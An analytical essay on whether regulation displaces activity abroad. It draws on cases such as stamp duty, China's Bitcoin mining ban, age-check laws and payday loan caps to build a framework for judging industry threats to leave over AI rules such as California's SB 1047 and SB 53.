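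The British government plans to replace stamp duty on shares with a securities transfer tax by late 2027, according to Investment Week's *Stamp Duty on shares to be replaced by Securities Transfer Tax* (2026). Under the draft law, the new tax will keep the rates of 0.5 and 1.5 percent, according to the government's explanatory notes, *Securities Transfer Tax* (2026). It will apply regardless of where the trade takes place or where the parties live. Companies will face a penalty if they register a transfer without evidence that the parties have met the reporting requirements.

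Companies can still avoid this kind of tax by moving themselves. In September 2026, a trade body for financial technology firms called for the abolition of stamp duty on shares to reverse a slump in London stock market listings (Norman, 2026, *Abolish stamp duty on shares to reverse London's IPO slump*). The duty has been 0.5 percent since 1986, through good and bad years for listings, so it can't explain the slump by itself. But it could matter more now because other trading costs have fallen.

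The draft law also exempts some transfers into depositary receipt schemes from the 1.5 percent charge, including transfers made to raise new capital, and it exempts later trades inside the schemes. A British company that lists in New York through such a scheme may therefore be able to spare its investors the tax. To make London more attractive, the UK government has exempted newly listed companies' shares for three years, under its *Stamp Duty Reserve Tax* (2025). If the exemption works, more companies should list in London than in a comparable period without it, and they should stay after it ends.

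### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners use specialised computers to compete to solve a numerical puzzle, and the winner receives new bitcoins. The reward is the same in Texas as in Sichuan, so miners look for cheap electricity and a government that will leave them alone. In May 2021 China's State Council announced a crackdown, citing financial risk, and provinces closed mines over the following weeks.

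The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance uses the internet addresses of miners who connect to several large mining pools, groups that share computing power and rewards, to estimate where miners are located. China's share of global mining had already fallen from about 75 percent in September 2019 to 46 percent in April 2021, and it was zero in July and August 2021. Between April and August 2021, the United States' share rose from 17 to 35 percent and Kazakhstan's from 8 to 18 percent.

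Then, in September, China's share jumped to 22 percent, and it was still 21 percent in January 2022. Miners could not have rebuilt an industry of that size in a month. The Cambridge researchers thought it more likely that many miners had never stopped, and had at first hidden their location by routing their connections through other countries. If so, the earlier figure of zero was wrong, and some of the apparent growth abroad was mining in China. The ban pushed some miners to other countries, while others kept mining secretly in China.

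Miners abroad gained from the ban even if no machine crossed a border, an automatic effect that few industries share. At the time, Bitcoin paid out about 900 new bitcoins a day, however many machines were running. When machines drop out, the software makes the puzzle that miners solve easier, so the remaining machines share the same reward. If miners with 40 percent of the computing power shut down, each remaining machine earns about 67 percent more, which gives its owner a reason to buy another.

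The world's computing power for bitcoin mining fell by 38 percent at first but was back to its earlier level by the end of 2021. Miners outside China would probably have expanded anyway, because the price of bitcoin reached a record in November, so the displacement rate was probably lower than the rate of about 1 that the recovery suggests.

The move also made mining dirtier. *Revisiting Bitcoin's carbon footprint* (De Vries and colleagues, 2022) estimated that the electricity miners used caused 478 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour on average in 2020 and 558 grams in August 2021, 17 percent more. Chinese miners had used a lot of hydropower in the rainy season, while many of their replacements relied on coal and gas. The move was therefore worse for the climate, but a Chinese official worried about speculation or local power shortages would have had no problem with mining in Kazakhstan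 and would have seen the hidden mines in China as the failure.

### Age checks for pornography

In January 2023, Louisiana began requiring websites with a substantial amount of pornography to verify that visitors were adults, and many other states followed. Pornhub, one of the largest of these sites, checked ages in Louisiana but blocked visitors from many other states instead. Its owner, Aylo, said that its Louisiana traffic had fallen by about 80 percent and that users had moved to sites that ignored the law. Aylo had an interest in making that argument, and it could not tell from its own traffic figures where the users had gone.

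Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, looked for changes in Google Trends, which shows how popular a search term is over time. They used synthetic control, with other states as the comparison, and published their plan before doing the analysis. They also ran a "multiverse" analysis, which repeats the test with different reasonable choices, such as different dates, to check that the result did not depend on any one choice.

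Lang and colleagues report that three months after the age-check laws, searches for the largest site that complied had fallen by 51 percent, while searches for the largest site that did not comply had risen by 48.1 percent. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs) had risen by 23.6 percent. A VPN makes a user appear to be somewhere else, so someone in a state that requires age checks can visit Pornhub as if from a state that does not.

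The 51 percent fall and the 48 percent rise are percentages of different amounts, so they don't give the displacement rate on their own. If the two sites had each started with 100 searches, the rate would be 48/51, or 0.94. If the non-compliant site had started with only 40, it would have gained 19 searches, and the rate would be 0.38. Other non-compliant sites may also have gained searches, which would raise the rate.

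Searches are also an imperfect measure of use. Regular visitors may type in a site's address without searching, and people may look up VPNs because they have read about the law. George Ford, chief economist of the Phoenix Center, a Washington think tank, also used Google Trends data on searches for "VPN" and "free porn", and argued that the laws were easy to circumvent. Biometric Update's *Age verification for porn has unintended Constitutional costs* criticised the study for falling into "fairly well established traps".

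The bigger problem is that search data do not separate adults from the children the laws exist to protect. If most of the people who switched were adults unwilling to show identification, the displacement rate for all users could be high while the laws still kept many children away. A ten-year-old who comes across Pornhub by accident is less likely to install a VPN than a determined sixteen-year-old. But if teenagers switched as readily as adults, the laws may have sent them to sites with less moderation, which is what Aylo said had happened.

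A state has little power to enforce an age-verification law against a website run from another country. Sites that ignore the law are free and easy to switch to, which puts the sites that obey it at a disadvantage. In 2025, the Supreme Court ruled that states may require proof of age for material that is obscene to minors (Vance, 2026). The laws are therefore likely to last long enough for researchers to survey what teenagers watch.

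### The price cap on payday loans

Payday loans are small, expensive loans that borrowers are supposed to repay within weeks. From January 2015, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) limited interest and fees to 0.8 percent of the loan a day, charges for late payment to £15, and total interest and charges to the amount borrowed. Someone who borrowed £100 for thirty days and repaid on time would pay at most £24 in interest and fees. Lenders warned that a cap would make them turn away riskier customers, who would then go to illegal lenders.

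Before the cap took effect, the FCA predicted that about 7 percent of borrowers, some 70,000 people, would no longer be able to get a payday loan. When it reviewed the cap in 2017, it found no evidence that being turned down had made people more likely to use illegal lenders. Many had borrowed from friends or family, or had gone without.

This evidence is too weak to rule out displacement. People may not admit to owing money to a loan shark, especially in a survey for a regulator. The FCA had also limited how often lenders could roll a loan over or try to take money from a borrower's account, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the cap. In 2022 the Centre for Social Justice, a British think tank, estimated that as many as 1.08 million people in England could be borrowing from illegal lenders, far more than an official estimate of about 310,000 in 2010. But the two estimates used different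 methods, and household finances changed a lot between 2010 and 2022.

Less displacement is likely here than with pornography, though. Illegal lenders may threaten or hurt people who don't pay, so they are a poor substitute even for someone short of money. The cap also left a legal market in place, and most existing borrowers could still use it at a lower price, so they had no reason to look elsewhere.

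Some of the lost loans were also probably not worth replacing. *How Do Payday Loans Affect Borrowers?* (Gathergood, Guttman-Kenney and Hunt, 2019) compared applicants whose credit scores were just high enough for a loan with otherwise nearly identical applicants who just missed out. A loan brought brief relief, but over the following months the successful applicants defaulted on more debts and were more likely to exceed their overdraft limits. If a rule suppresses a product that leaves many of its users worse off, some of them may stop using it rather than replace it.

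### Counting foreign encryption products

American software companies did more than most industries to document a claim that regulation would push business abroad. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. For much of the 1990s, the United States generally let companies export mass-market encryption software freely only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. In 1995, a French student broke a key of that length in eight days using his institutions' computers. The companies said foreign customers would buy strong encryption from foreign suppliers, so the controls would reduce American sales without keeping the technology from criminals or hostile governments.

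Researchers at George Washington University and NAI Labs checked whether those suppliers existed. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than a count in December 1997. NAI Labs belonged to Network Associates, which sold the encryption program PGP and so stood to gain from looser rules. But anyone could look up the listed products, whereas outsiders cannot check a company's private prediction that it will leave.

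The count is strong evidence that foreign suppliers existed, but weaker evidence that they offered the kind of products the rule restricted. The researchers could confirm that at least 167 of the 805 products, about a fifth, used strong encryption. They judged foreign products comparable in quality on average, but a good algorithm does not guarantee security, because a programming mistake can make the encryption easy to bypass. The foreign availability test for export controls includes quality for the same reason.

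As with China's etching machines, the foreign encryption industry might have grown without the US controls, since internet use was rising fast. The encryption program PGP is better evidence of displacement. The export rules covered electronic copies of its code but not printed books, so its supporters published the code as books, sent them to Europe and scanned them. In 1998 Network Associates began selling a strong version abroad through its Dutch subsidiary, using software from a Swiss company. The United States substantially relaxed the controls in January 2000, after years of lobbying and court challenges.

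Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016) repeated the exercise in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, when American officials were arguing for a way to read encrypted messages. They found 865 products, 546 of them from outside the United States, and 44 percent of the foreign ones were free. American and foreign products did not differ in advertised strength, though the survey did not test their security. They argued that an American requirement to build in access for the police would mainly affect people who didn't bother to switch.

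A count of products can't settle that, because it gives an obscure program with a hundred users the same weight as WhatsApp, which had a billion. Most people use whatever comes with their phone or whatever their friends use, so a rule that covered a few large American companies could reach most of the world's encrypted messages. But criminals who expected the police to read their messages would have the strongest reason to switch. Even if only 2 percent of users moved to foreign products, they could include many of the people the rule was meant to catch.

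## From the record to a starting estimate for AI

The outcomes in tobacco, carbon pricing and finance can provide a first estimate of displacement for a proposed AI rule, before anyone looks at AI data. Writing the estimate down beforehand makes it harder to choose whichever AI example suits one's view. The procedure has four steps:

1. Specify what the rule requires and whom it binds.
2. Judge how far the rule meets the five conditions below, separately for companies that might relocate, rivals that might expand and users who might switch.
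3. Find past rules that met similar conditions, and use their displacement rates as a range.
4. Compare that range with the rule's break-even rate.

### Five conditions for high displacement

A company or user gains by escaping a rule if

rC > M + V + pF

C is the cost of complying, and r is the share of that cost that escaping avoids. M is the cost of moving, V is the value lost if the substitute is worse, p is the chance that the authorities catch the escape, and F is the penalty.

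Suppose complying costs an AI company $20 million a year. Moving abroad would cost the equivalent of $8 million a year, and having less experienced staff there would cost another $4 million. Moving is legal, so there is no penalty. If moving avoids the whole cost of complying, the company gains $8 million a year. But if the rule also covers models sold in the country it left, and the company keeps selling there, moving might avoid only a quarter of the cost, or $5 million. The company would then lose $7 million a year by moving.

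Four of the five conditions for high displacement come from this inequality. The fifth concerns supply, because people can switch only if someone elsewhere can serve them.

- Cheap escape: complying costs more than moving or switching.
- Good substitute: the product or location outside the rule is about as good.
- Tied to place: the rule covers production or services in one place, so anyone elsewhere is legally free of it, even when selling to customers in that place.
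- Little risk: escaping is legal, or the authorities rarely punish it.
- Independent supply: the unregulated supplier needs nothing that the regulated side could withhold.

A government can influence some of these when it writes the rule. Legal Planet's *Misestimating Regulatory Costs* (2022), which discusses a US rule on mercury pollution, recommends letting companies choose how to comply, since this generally lowers the cost. It also notes that some rules provide a way out if compliance proves much more expensive than expected.

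| Rule | Cheap escape | Good substitute | Tied to place | Little risk | Independent supply | Displacement found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain packs, Australia | No | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | None detected |
| Tobacco tax, Australia, by 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | High |
| EU carbon price, industry | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Low |
| US state carbon prices, electricity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Medium |
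| Swedish share tax, foreign investors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | High |
| British stamp duty, trading abroad | No | Yes | No | No | No | Low |
| Chinese ban on Bitcoin mining | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | High |
| US age checks for pornography | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Medium to high |
| British cap on payday loans | No | No | No | Unclear | Yes | Little detected |

Cheap escape is the condition that comes closest to predicting displacement, which was medium or high wherever escape was cheap and low or undetected elsewhere. Some of this agreement is hindsight, because it is easy to judge that escape was worthwhile after seeing people escape. For a new rule, one has to judge from prices and costs before anyone has moved.

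A rule that applies to sales can still cause displacement if sellers can ignore it. Australia's tobacco tax and the American age checks cover sales or services to local customers, but illegal tobacconists and foreign websites have ignored them with little risk. Stamp duty worked better because a British company won't register a buyer who hasn't paid it. A market-access rule should therefore work better on a large AI company with customers and assets in the country than on an anonymous website.

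The cases provide very little evidence about independent supply. Stamp duty is the only case in which the regulated country controlled something that people elsewhere needed. This gap makes displacement in AI harder to estimate, because control of advanced chips could greatly affect it.

### Scores for the three versions of the AI claim

A rule on where companies train models scores medium for relocation. A model trained abroad works just as well, moving the training is legal, and Stability AI already does all its training outside the UK. But data centres are expensive and researchers may not want to move. A rule that applies to every model sold in the country scores low, because a company can escape it only by giving up its customers there.

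OpenAI would probably score relocation higher, at least for copyright rules, and Abiri lower. They disagree mainly about whether regulation drives investment away or attracts it. The score also depends on what other countries do. Lancieri (2025) argues in *AI regulation* that governments face a trade-off between regulatory arbitrage, in which companies exploit differences between countries' rules, and fragmentation. Groups of countries with similar interests may harmonise their rules, which would leave companies fewer places to relocate to, but Lancieri expects conflicting interests to make this difficult.

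The rival-country version scores low to medium. Chinese laboratories would need more chips to benefit from any customers or staff they gained because of an American rule, and IFP's estimate suggests that China cannot make enough of its own. The score would be lower if Chinese developers rely heavily on distilling American models.

Someone who expects China to make or buy enough chips soon would score this version higher. Abiri's figures on the shrinking gap between American and Chinese systems support a higher score for the substitute's quality, but they don't show that an American rule would make China do more. Someone who fears losing a race may think the displacement rate is the wrong measure, for the reasons Matt Reardon gave.

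User switching scores high for people who want something the rule forbids, and low for most others. Open-weight models make switching free and low-risk, but most people don't need the forbidden features and will probably keep using whatever is convenient. Experts would disagree about how good the free models are at the dangerous task in question, and about whether supervised access, which *The Open-Weight Paradox* recommends, would satisfy enough legitimate users to keep them from switching.

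### Predictions of what rules will cost

Companies and regulators have to predict the cost of complying with a rule before it takes effect, and that cost partly determines whether escaping the rule is cheaper. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compares regulators' predictions for 28 rules, mostly on pollution and workplace safety, with later estimates of the actual costs. Regulators had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for only 3.

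Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson's 1999 working paper of the same title explains the test. They counted a prediction as accurate if the later estimate was within 25 percent of it or inside its stated margin of error. They left out industry's predictions because companies may exaggerate costs for strategic reasons.

Regulators did better at predicting the cost per unit, such as the cost of removing a tonne of pollution. For rules from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), overestimates of unit cost were about as common as underestimates. Their estimates of total cost were too high largely because the rules achieved less than regulators had expected. If a regulator expects 100 factories to spend $200,000 each on complying, but only 60 do, the total will be $12 million instead of $20 million, even though the estimate per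 factory was right.

A lower total cost than predicted can mean a rule failed. Industry spent far less than expected on OSHA's 1976 standard for coke ovens, mainly because many companies didn't fully comply. The unit cost is more informative about displacement, since each company compares its own cost of complying with its own cost of moving.

Companies also found cheaper ways to comply. When US officials were considering a limit on the chemical hexachlorobenzene, they expected it to require destroying at least 17,000 cattle. After the limit took effect, farmers changed their practices and destroyed only three cows. Estimated unit costs were consistently too high for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits, which reward companies for finding cheaper methods.

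But a low final cost does not prove that the original warning was false. Harrington and colleagues point out that industry protests can delay a rule, which gives companies time to find cheaper methods. The rule might have cost as much as industry predicted if it had taken effect at once.

Industry's own predictions have been less accurate. *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson 2011) cites a study by Hart Hodges of 12 environmental and workplace rules, based mostly on industry's predictions. In 11 cases, the predicted cost was more than double the later cost. Goodstein and Hodges described one such case in The American Prospect in 1997. When OSHA proposed a strict limit on workers' exposure to vinyl chloride, a Firestone executive said it put the industry "on a collision course with economic disaster". Researchers later estimated the cost at about $20 million a year,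 and the price of the plastic made from vinyl chloride rose by about 6 percent. Goodstein and Hodges also noted that predictions of the cost of cleaning up existing pollution had usually been too low.

A study of oil refineries near Los Angeles comes closer to testing displacement. Berman and Bui compared them with less regulated refineries in Texas and Louisiana and found that employment changed by about the same amount in both groups, according to the World Resources Institute's *For EPA Regulations, Cost Predictions Are Overstated*. If refiners had moved jobs from California to Texas, the comparison would have included both the loss and the gain, so the study is less likely to have missed a large move.

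Later reviews found a weaker tendency to overestimate costs. According to Simpson, the US Office of Management and Budget reported in 2005 that regulators had overestimated the cost of 16 of the 40 rules with comparable figures, underestimated 12 and been about right on 12. Some of the OMB review's evidence came from Harrington and colleagues, so it is not independent of their review. *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern, 2018) reported 34 comparisons of predicted and actual outcomes, which showed a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. The exceptions included a renewable fuel requirement, whose costs at times exceeded EPA's estimate by as much as 1,400 percent.

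*A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) examined 28 studies of 13 EPA rules and could not determine whether EPA generally overestimated or underestimated costs. For 10 of the 13 rules, companies complied differently than EPA had expected. Carmakers, for instance, mostly reformulated their paints to reduce toxic emissions, while EPA had expected most plants to install more expensive equipment.

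For AI, this record is a reason to check whether a claim still holds if compliance costs half as much as the company predicts. In the earlier example, halving the cost from $20 million to $10 million would make complying cheaper than moving, even if moving avoided the whole cost. Halving is only a check, because nobody has shown that AI companies exaggerate by a factor of two, and costs under the renewable fuel rule were far higher than predicted.

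### Why a simple success rate misleads

If 80 percent of past warnings about displacement had been wrong, giving the next one a 20 percent chance of being right could be a mistake, partly because rare, large effects can matter more than the usual outcome. Suppose nine rules out of ten cost $50 million and the tenth costs $550 million. The average is $100 million, so someone who predicts $100 million every time will be right on average but too high 90 percent of the time.

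Simpson, an EPA economist, makes this argument about regulatory costs. He also warns against averaging the ratio of predicted to actual cost. If a rule is equally likely to cost 50 or 150, the best prediction is 100, but the average ratio is 1.33, which makes an unbiased prediction look a third too high. Using a different test on the 18 rules with suitable data, he could not show that regulators were biased. Individual predictions were still very inaccurate, ranging from about a fifth of the actual cost to 11 times the actual cost. *Counting the Cost of European Union Regulation, You Couldn't Make It Up* argues instead that comparisons of predicted and actual costs point to systematic overestimation, partly because companies know more about their costs than officials do.

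Researchers also don't choose cases at random. Hahn and Tetlock, whom Morgenstern quotes, suggest that academics may prefer rules "where there is likely to be a publishable finding". Morgenstern's project tried to avoid this by studying whole classes of rules, but the data were inadequate. Harrington and colleagues found surprisingly many rules with economic incentives in their sample, which economists like to study and which produce convenient price data. EPA concluded from its retrospective study that four cases were too few to generalize about how it estimates costs. The tobacco, carbon and finance cases weren't selected at random either, since researchers and journalists have paid most attention to the dramatic ones.

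Warnings that persuade a government to drop a rule never get tested. Suppose industries make 100 warnings, 40 of which are true, and governments drop the rule in 30 of the true cases and 10 of the false ones. The warning then comes true for 10 of the 60 rules that remain. Researchers would find that 17 percent of warnings were true, when the real figure was 40 percent. If governments instead gave in to the most powerful industries, whether or not their warnings were true, the researchers' figure could be too high, too low or accurate.

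Partial concessions, such as Europe's free carbon allowances, also leave the original warning untested. For these reasons, a rough displacement rate from a few comparable cases is more useful than the share of past warnings that came true. A company's threat to leave can then raise or lower the estimate, depending on how hard the threat would be to fake.

### How the choice of comparison changes the estimate

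In the earlier break-even example, a rule prevented 10 units of harm before displacement if it only created paperwork, and 37 if it also made the remaining activity safer. Complete displacement added 30 units. Each comparison below leads to a different result:

| Closest comparison | Displacement rate | Net harm prevented, paperwork only | Net harm prevented, safer remaining activity |
|---|---|---|---|
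| Plain packs, Australia | 0 | 10 | 37 |
| EU carbon price, within multinationals | 0.14 | 5.8 | 32.8 |
| California's carbon price, electricity | 0.45 | −3.5 | 23.5 |
| Swedish share tax, foreign investors | 1 | −20 | 7 |
| Australian tobacco tax, 2017–2025 | 1.36 | −30.8 | −3.8 |

These rates differ in reliability. The 0.14 is an upper limit, the 0.45 comes from a model, and the 1.36 is not a causal estimate. Still, choosing Sweden rather than Europe's carbon price as the comparison changes the estimate far more than any likely refinement of either figure, so an advocate who had already decided what to conclude could choose a comparison to support almost any answer.

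The choice of comparison should depend on the conditions a rule meets, not on how much its subject resembles AI. A rule that makes data centres more expensive to run is more like carbon pricing, because the equipment is expensive and hard to move. If a developer can avoid a training rule by renting computers in another country, the Swedish tax is a closer match. Tobacco and age checks are better comparisons for a forbidden service that users can get free with little risk.

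A reasonable starting range for relocation is 0 to 0.2 under a well-enforced market-access rule, and 0.15 to 1 under a rule tied to the place of training. A range of 0 to 0.3 is reasonable for rival countries while chips remain scarce, since their gains would resemble the sales that foreign steelmakers take from European ones. A range of 0.4 to 1 is plausible for people determined to use a forbidden feature, though the rate for all users should be much lower. These ranges are judgements from a few imperfect cases, and someone who weighs the cases differently could reasonably double or halve any upper limit that is below 1.

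Someone unsure whether Europe's carbon price or Sweden's share tax is the better guide could give each a 50 percent weight. The resulting rate of 0.57 is too high for the paperwork rule to break even, since its limit is 0.33, but well below the safety rule's limit of 1.23. If harm rises in proportion to activity, this average is enough to calculate the expected harm. The full range is also worth reporting because it shows which rules' results depend on the choice of comparison.

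Averages are less useful when one success could cause a catastrophe. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 50 percent chance of publishing a model that helps amateurs make a biological weapon. The chance that at least one does so is 99.9 percent. If a rule stops all ten but two equally careful developers replace them abroad, the displacement rate is 0.2, but the chance of at least one such model is 75 percent.

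If each developer had only a 1 percent chance, the same rule would cut the overall risk from 9.6 to 2 percent, almost in proportion to the drop in the number of developers. A low displacement rate is therefore reassuring if each displaced developer would probably fail, perhaps because it couldn't get enough chips, but much less so if any competent team could succeed.

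## Telling a sincere warning from a lobbying tactic

A company's threat to leave a country because of a rule is, alone, weak evidence that it would leave. The threat might stop the rule, so a company that would stay has much the same reason to make it as one that would leave, and loses almost nothing by doing so.

Suppose a proposed AI rule affects 100 companies, and 20 of them would leave. Of those 20, 19 (95 percent) threaten to go. Of the 80 that would stay, 56 (70 percent) make the same threat as a bluff. The government hears 75 threats, of which 19, or about 25 percent, are sincere. A threat therefore raises the estimated chance that a company will leave by only about 5 points, from 20 percent to 25 percent. Silence is more informative, because only one of the 25 silent companies, or 4 percent, would leave.

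A costly signal is an act too expensive for a bluffing company to imitate, such as signing a long lease on offices abroad. Suppose that half of the sincere companies sign such a lease but only 5 percent of the bluffers do. On average, 9.5 sincere companies and 2.8 bluffers sign, so a company that has both threatened to leave and signed has about a 77 percent chance of leaving. For a company that threatens but doesn't sign, the chance falls to about 15 percent, lower than before it made the threat.

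The results depend heavily on these invented figures. If only 30 percent of the companies that would stay were willing to bluff, a threat alone would raise the estimated chance that a company will leave from 20 to 44 percent.

A signal also has to be expensive compared with what the company hopes to gain. Suppose a rule would cost a company $50 million, and a foreign lease would raise its chance of stopping the rule by 20 percentage points. The lease is worth $10 million as a lobbying expense, so the company might pay $5 million for it as a bluff, but not $20 million. Large AI companies also open foreign offices to win customers, so a lease is good evidence only if the company plans to move existing work there.

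### Six tests

Few companies sign a lease before a rule passes, so it helps to have other tests:

| Test | Suggests a sincere warning | Suggests a bluff |
|---|---|---|
| Investors and regulators | The company warns both of the same harm | It warns regulators and reassures investors |
| Money spent on moving | It has paid for premises or moved staff | It has spent nothing, though the rule is close |
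| Amount and date | It predicts how much will move and by when | It predicts large losses at no particular time |
| Fixes | It supports changes that would prevent displacement and keep the rule's protections | It accepts only changes that remove its own duties |
| Who paid for the evidence | Independent researchers reach similar results | Only studies that opponents paid for reach them |
| Changes of position | Its position changes when the evidence does | Its position changes when its interests do |

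An honest company can fail some of these tests. It may not know how many jobs it would move, or it may keep the number private to avoid alarming its staff. Industry funding is not a sure sign of exaggeration either. Tobacco companies' estimates of illicit trade were usually too high, but recent ones for Australia were too low.

The results are also hard to combine. If a trade association pays for a forecast and the forecast is vague, the association may have wanted it vague. Counting the funding and the vagueness as independent evidence would then exaggerate the case against it.

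### What oil companies told regulators and investors

The legal scholar James Coleman tried the first test on American oil companies in *How Cheap Is Corporate Talk*. The Renewable Fuel Standard requires fuel suppliers to use set amounts of renewable fuel, such as ethanol. The EPA consulted companies on the standard almost every year, so Coleman could compare their comments with what they told investors at the time.

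Companies that opposed the standard told the EPA of about three ways it would harm them each year, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Two Audiences, Two Stories* (2015). In their disclosures to investors, they mentioned fewer than one on average. They most often complained to the EPA that compliance was infeasible and that it would raise production costs. Some of the companies that called the rules infeasible also told investors they were well placed to meet the tougher targets planned for later years.

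Companies have a legal reason to be more careful about what they tell investors than what they tell regulators. There is no penalty for deceiving regulators, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog, but a company that misleads investors may be liable under US securities law. Facebook, for instance, agreed to pay $100 million for misleading investors about the risk that others would misuse its users' data. *Measuring Regulatory Barriers Using Annual Reports of Firms* (2023) cites this case to argue that annual reports are a good source on how much regulation burdens companies.

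But companies also want investors to think they will prosper under any rule, so they may understate the harm to investors as well as overstate it to regulators. Coleman recommends that regulators use the comparison to judge whether industry warnings are sincere, and that those who enforce securities law use it to find companies hiding regulatory risks. The comparison alone does not show which audience heard the truth. Both may have, because a harm can be real and still too small to matter to a large oil company's shareholders.

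A warning that first appears in a company's annual report when a government proposes a rule is better evidence about that rule than an older complaint. Companies are reluctant to remove a problem from their reports once they have mentioned it, so an older complaint may just be left over from previous years.

### SB 1047

In February 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to test whether their models could help someone cause mass casualties or attack public infrastructure. They would also have needed yearly outside audits and a way to shut their models down.

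Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to Local News Matters, a San Francisco Bay Area news site. More than 130 start-up founders signed a letter warning that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech". Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that OpenAI's leaders also opposed the bill.

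The consultancy Encina Advisors made the broadest forecast. It concluded that "substantial portions" of California's AI-related industries would close or leave, according to CalChamber Alert's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes*. The California Chamber of Commerce, which led a coalition of business groups against the bill, publishes CalChamber Alert. The article does not say who paid for the analysis.

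The forecast, as CalChamber Alert presents it, has no amount or date. It does include figures for one AI-related sector, which employed 111,259 people in California in 2023. They paid about $1.86 billion in state income tax. If a tenth of that sector left, California would lose about $186 million a year, and if half left, it would lose $930 million. Either loss could count as "substantial". The forecast also combines companies that would close with companies that would move, though only those that move would be displaced.

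Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor, made a more precise prediction that foreign open models, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American ones within a year if the bill passed. A public ranking of models that he had helped devise could have provided a check. But three of the top six open models in that ranking were already Chinese, so a Chinese lead a year later might only have continued the trend. Stoica also had a commercial interest as a co-founder of Databricks, an AI company built on open-source software.

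The bill's restrictions applied only to models that cost more than $100 million or took more than a certain amount of compute to train, which left out nearly all start-ups. Opponents replied that start-ups depend on free models from large developers, who might stop releasing them for fear of being held responsible for misuse. Meta made this argument about its Llama models. A rule on large companies could plausibly harm small ones this way, but Meta's own decisions would have helped determine whether the prediction came true.

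Wiener said the industry had made similar threats before. He told start-up founders that when California passed a privacy law in 2018, opponents said "everyone was going to leave California", but they did not. Wiener wanted his bill to pass, so his account also needs checking. CalChamber Alert partly supports it, reporting that California was home to 32 of the 50 private AI companies that Forbes considered most promising. That rules out a general exodus, but some companies could still have left and been replaced by new ones.

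Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He had heard the industry's warnings, but eight of California's members of Congress had also written to him, describing the dangers the bill addressed as "hypothetical". Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, had also publicly opposed it. Given these other objections, the veto does not show that he believed companies would leave, and it prevented anyone from finding out whether they would have.

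### Reports that OpenAI might leave

In 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's leaders had discussed leaving California if the state put regulatory obstacles in the way of the company's plan to give investors shares in a new for-profit business. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*, $19 billion of funding depended on the plan. A coalition of foundations, nonprofits and unions wanted California's attorney general to make sure that the plan did not break the state's charity law. A spokesperson said there were no concrete plans to leave.

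The denial was about as easy to make as a threat. A company with no intention of moving would deny having plans, and so would one that was considering a move but didn't want to antagonise the attorney general or unsettle its employees. The report could also put pressure on officials without committing OpenAI to anything, though there is no evidence that the company leaked it for that purpose.

It is also unclear how much a move would have achieved, because Delaware's attorney general was reviewing the plan too and leaving California would not have ended that review. The dispute was about charity law, so even a departure would have been weak evidence of how AI companies respond to safety rules.

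### SB 53 and why it cannot test the forecast

Wiener tried again in 2025 with a weaker bill, SB 53. While the legislature was considering it, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to Newsom. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), he urged the governor to protect start-ups from challenges such as "a liability regime that pushes them out of California". He also argued that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey American state laws and would benefit if inconsistent rules burdened their US competitors.

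Lehane did not estimate how many start-ups would leave or how much China would gain. As a remedy, he proposed that California treat a developer as complying with its rules if the developer had signed the EU's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. That would have reduced duplicate paperwork, which a company sincerely worried about compliance costs would want. However, OpenAI had announced the week before that it intended to sign the EU code, and it was already working with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The proposal would therefore have freed OpenAI from most of California's extra requirements in return for things it was doing anyway, which a company that was bluffing would also want.

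Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written shortly before the bill passed, calls it "much narrower" than SB 1047. SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report on each new model. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law sets no safety standard for models, and it omits SB 1047's requirements for outside audits and a way to shut models down.

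Lawmakers had already weakened SB 53 to meet objections. They dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for the full duties from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company at the new threshold. A developer that already publishes a detailed description of each new model can use that document for the required report.

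Under such a light law, even companies that would have left because of SB 1047 have little reason to go. In the previous section's example, moving abroad cost an AI company $12 million a year, including the loss of experienced staff. If SB 1047 would have cost that company $20 million a year and SB 53 costs it $2 million, it would have left under SB 1047 but will stay under SB 53. Its staying does not show that the warning about SB 1047 was false.

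No public study appears to have tracked where the developers covered by SB 53 employ researchers and train models since it passed, so it isn't established that all of them have stayed. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, which would be odd for a company planning to leave because of it. But Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". If companies can ignore the law without being punished, it gives them no reason to move.

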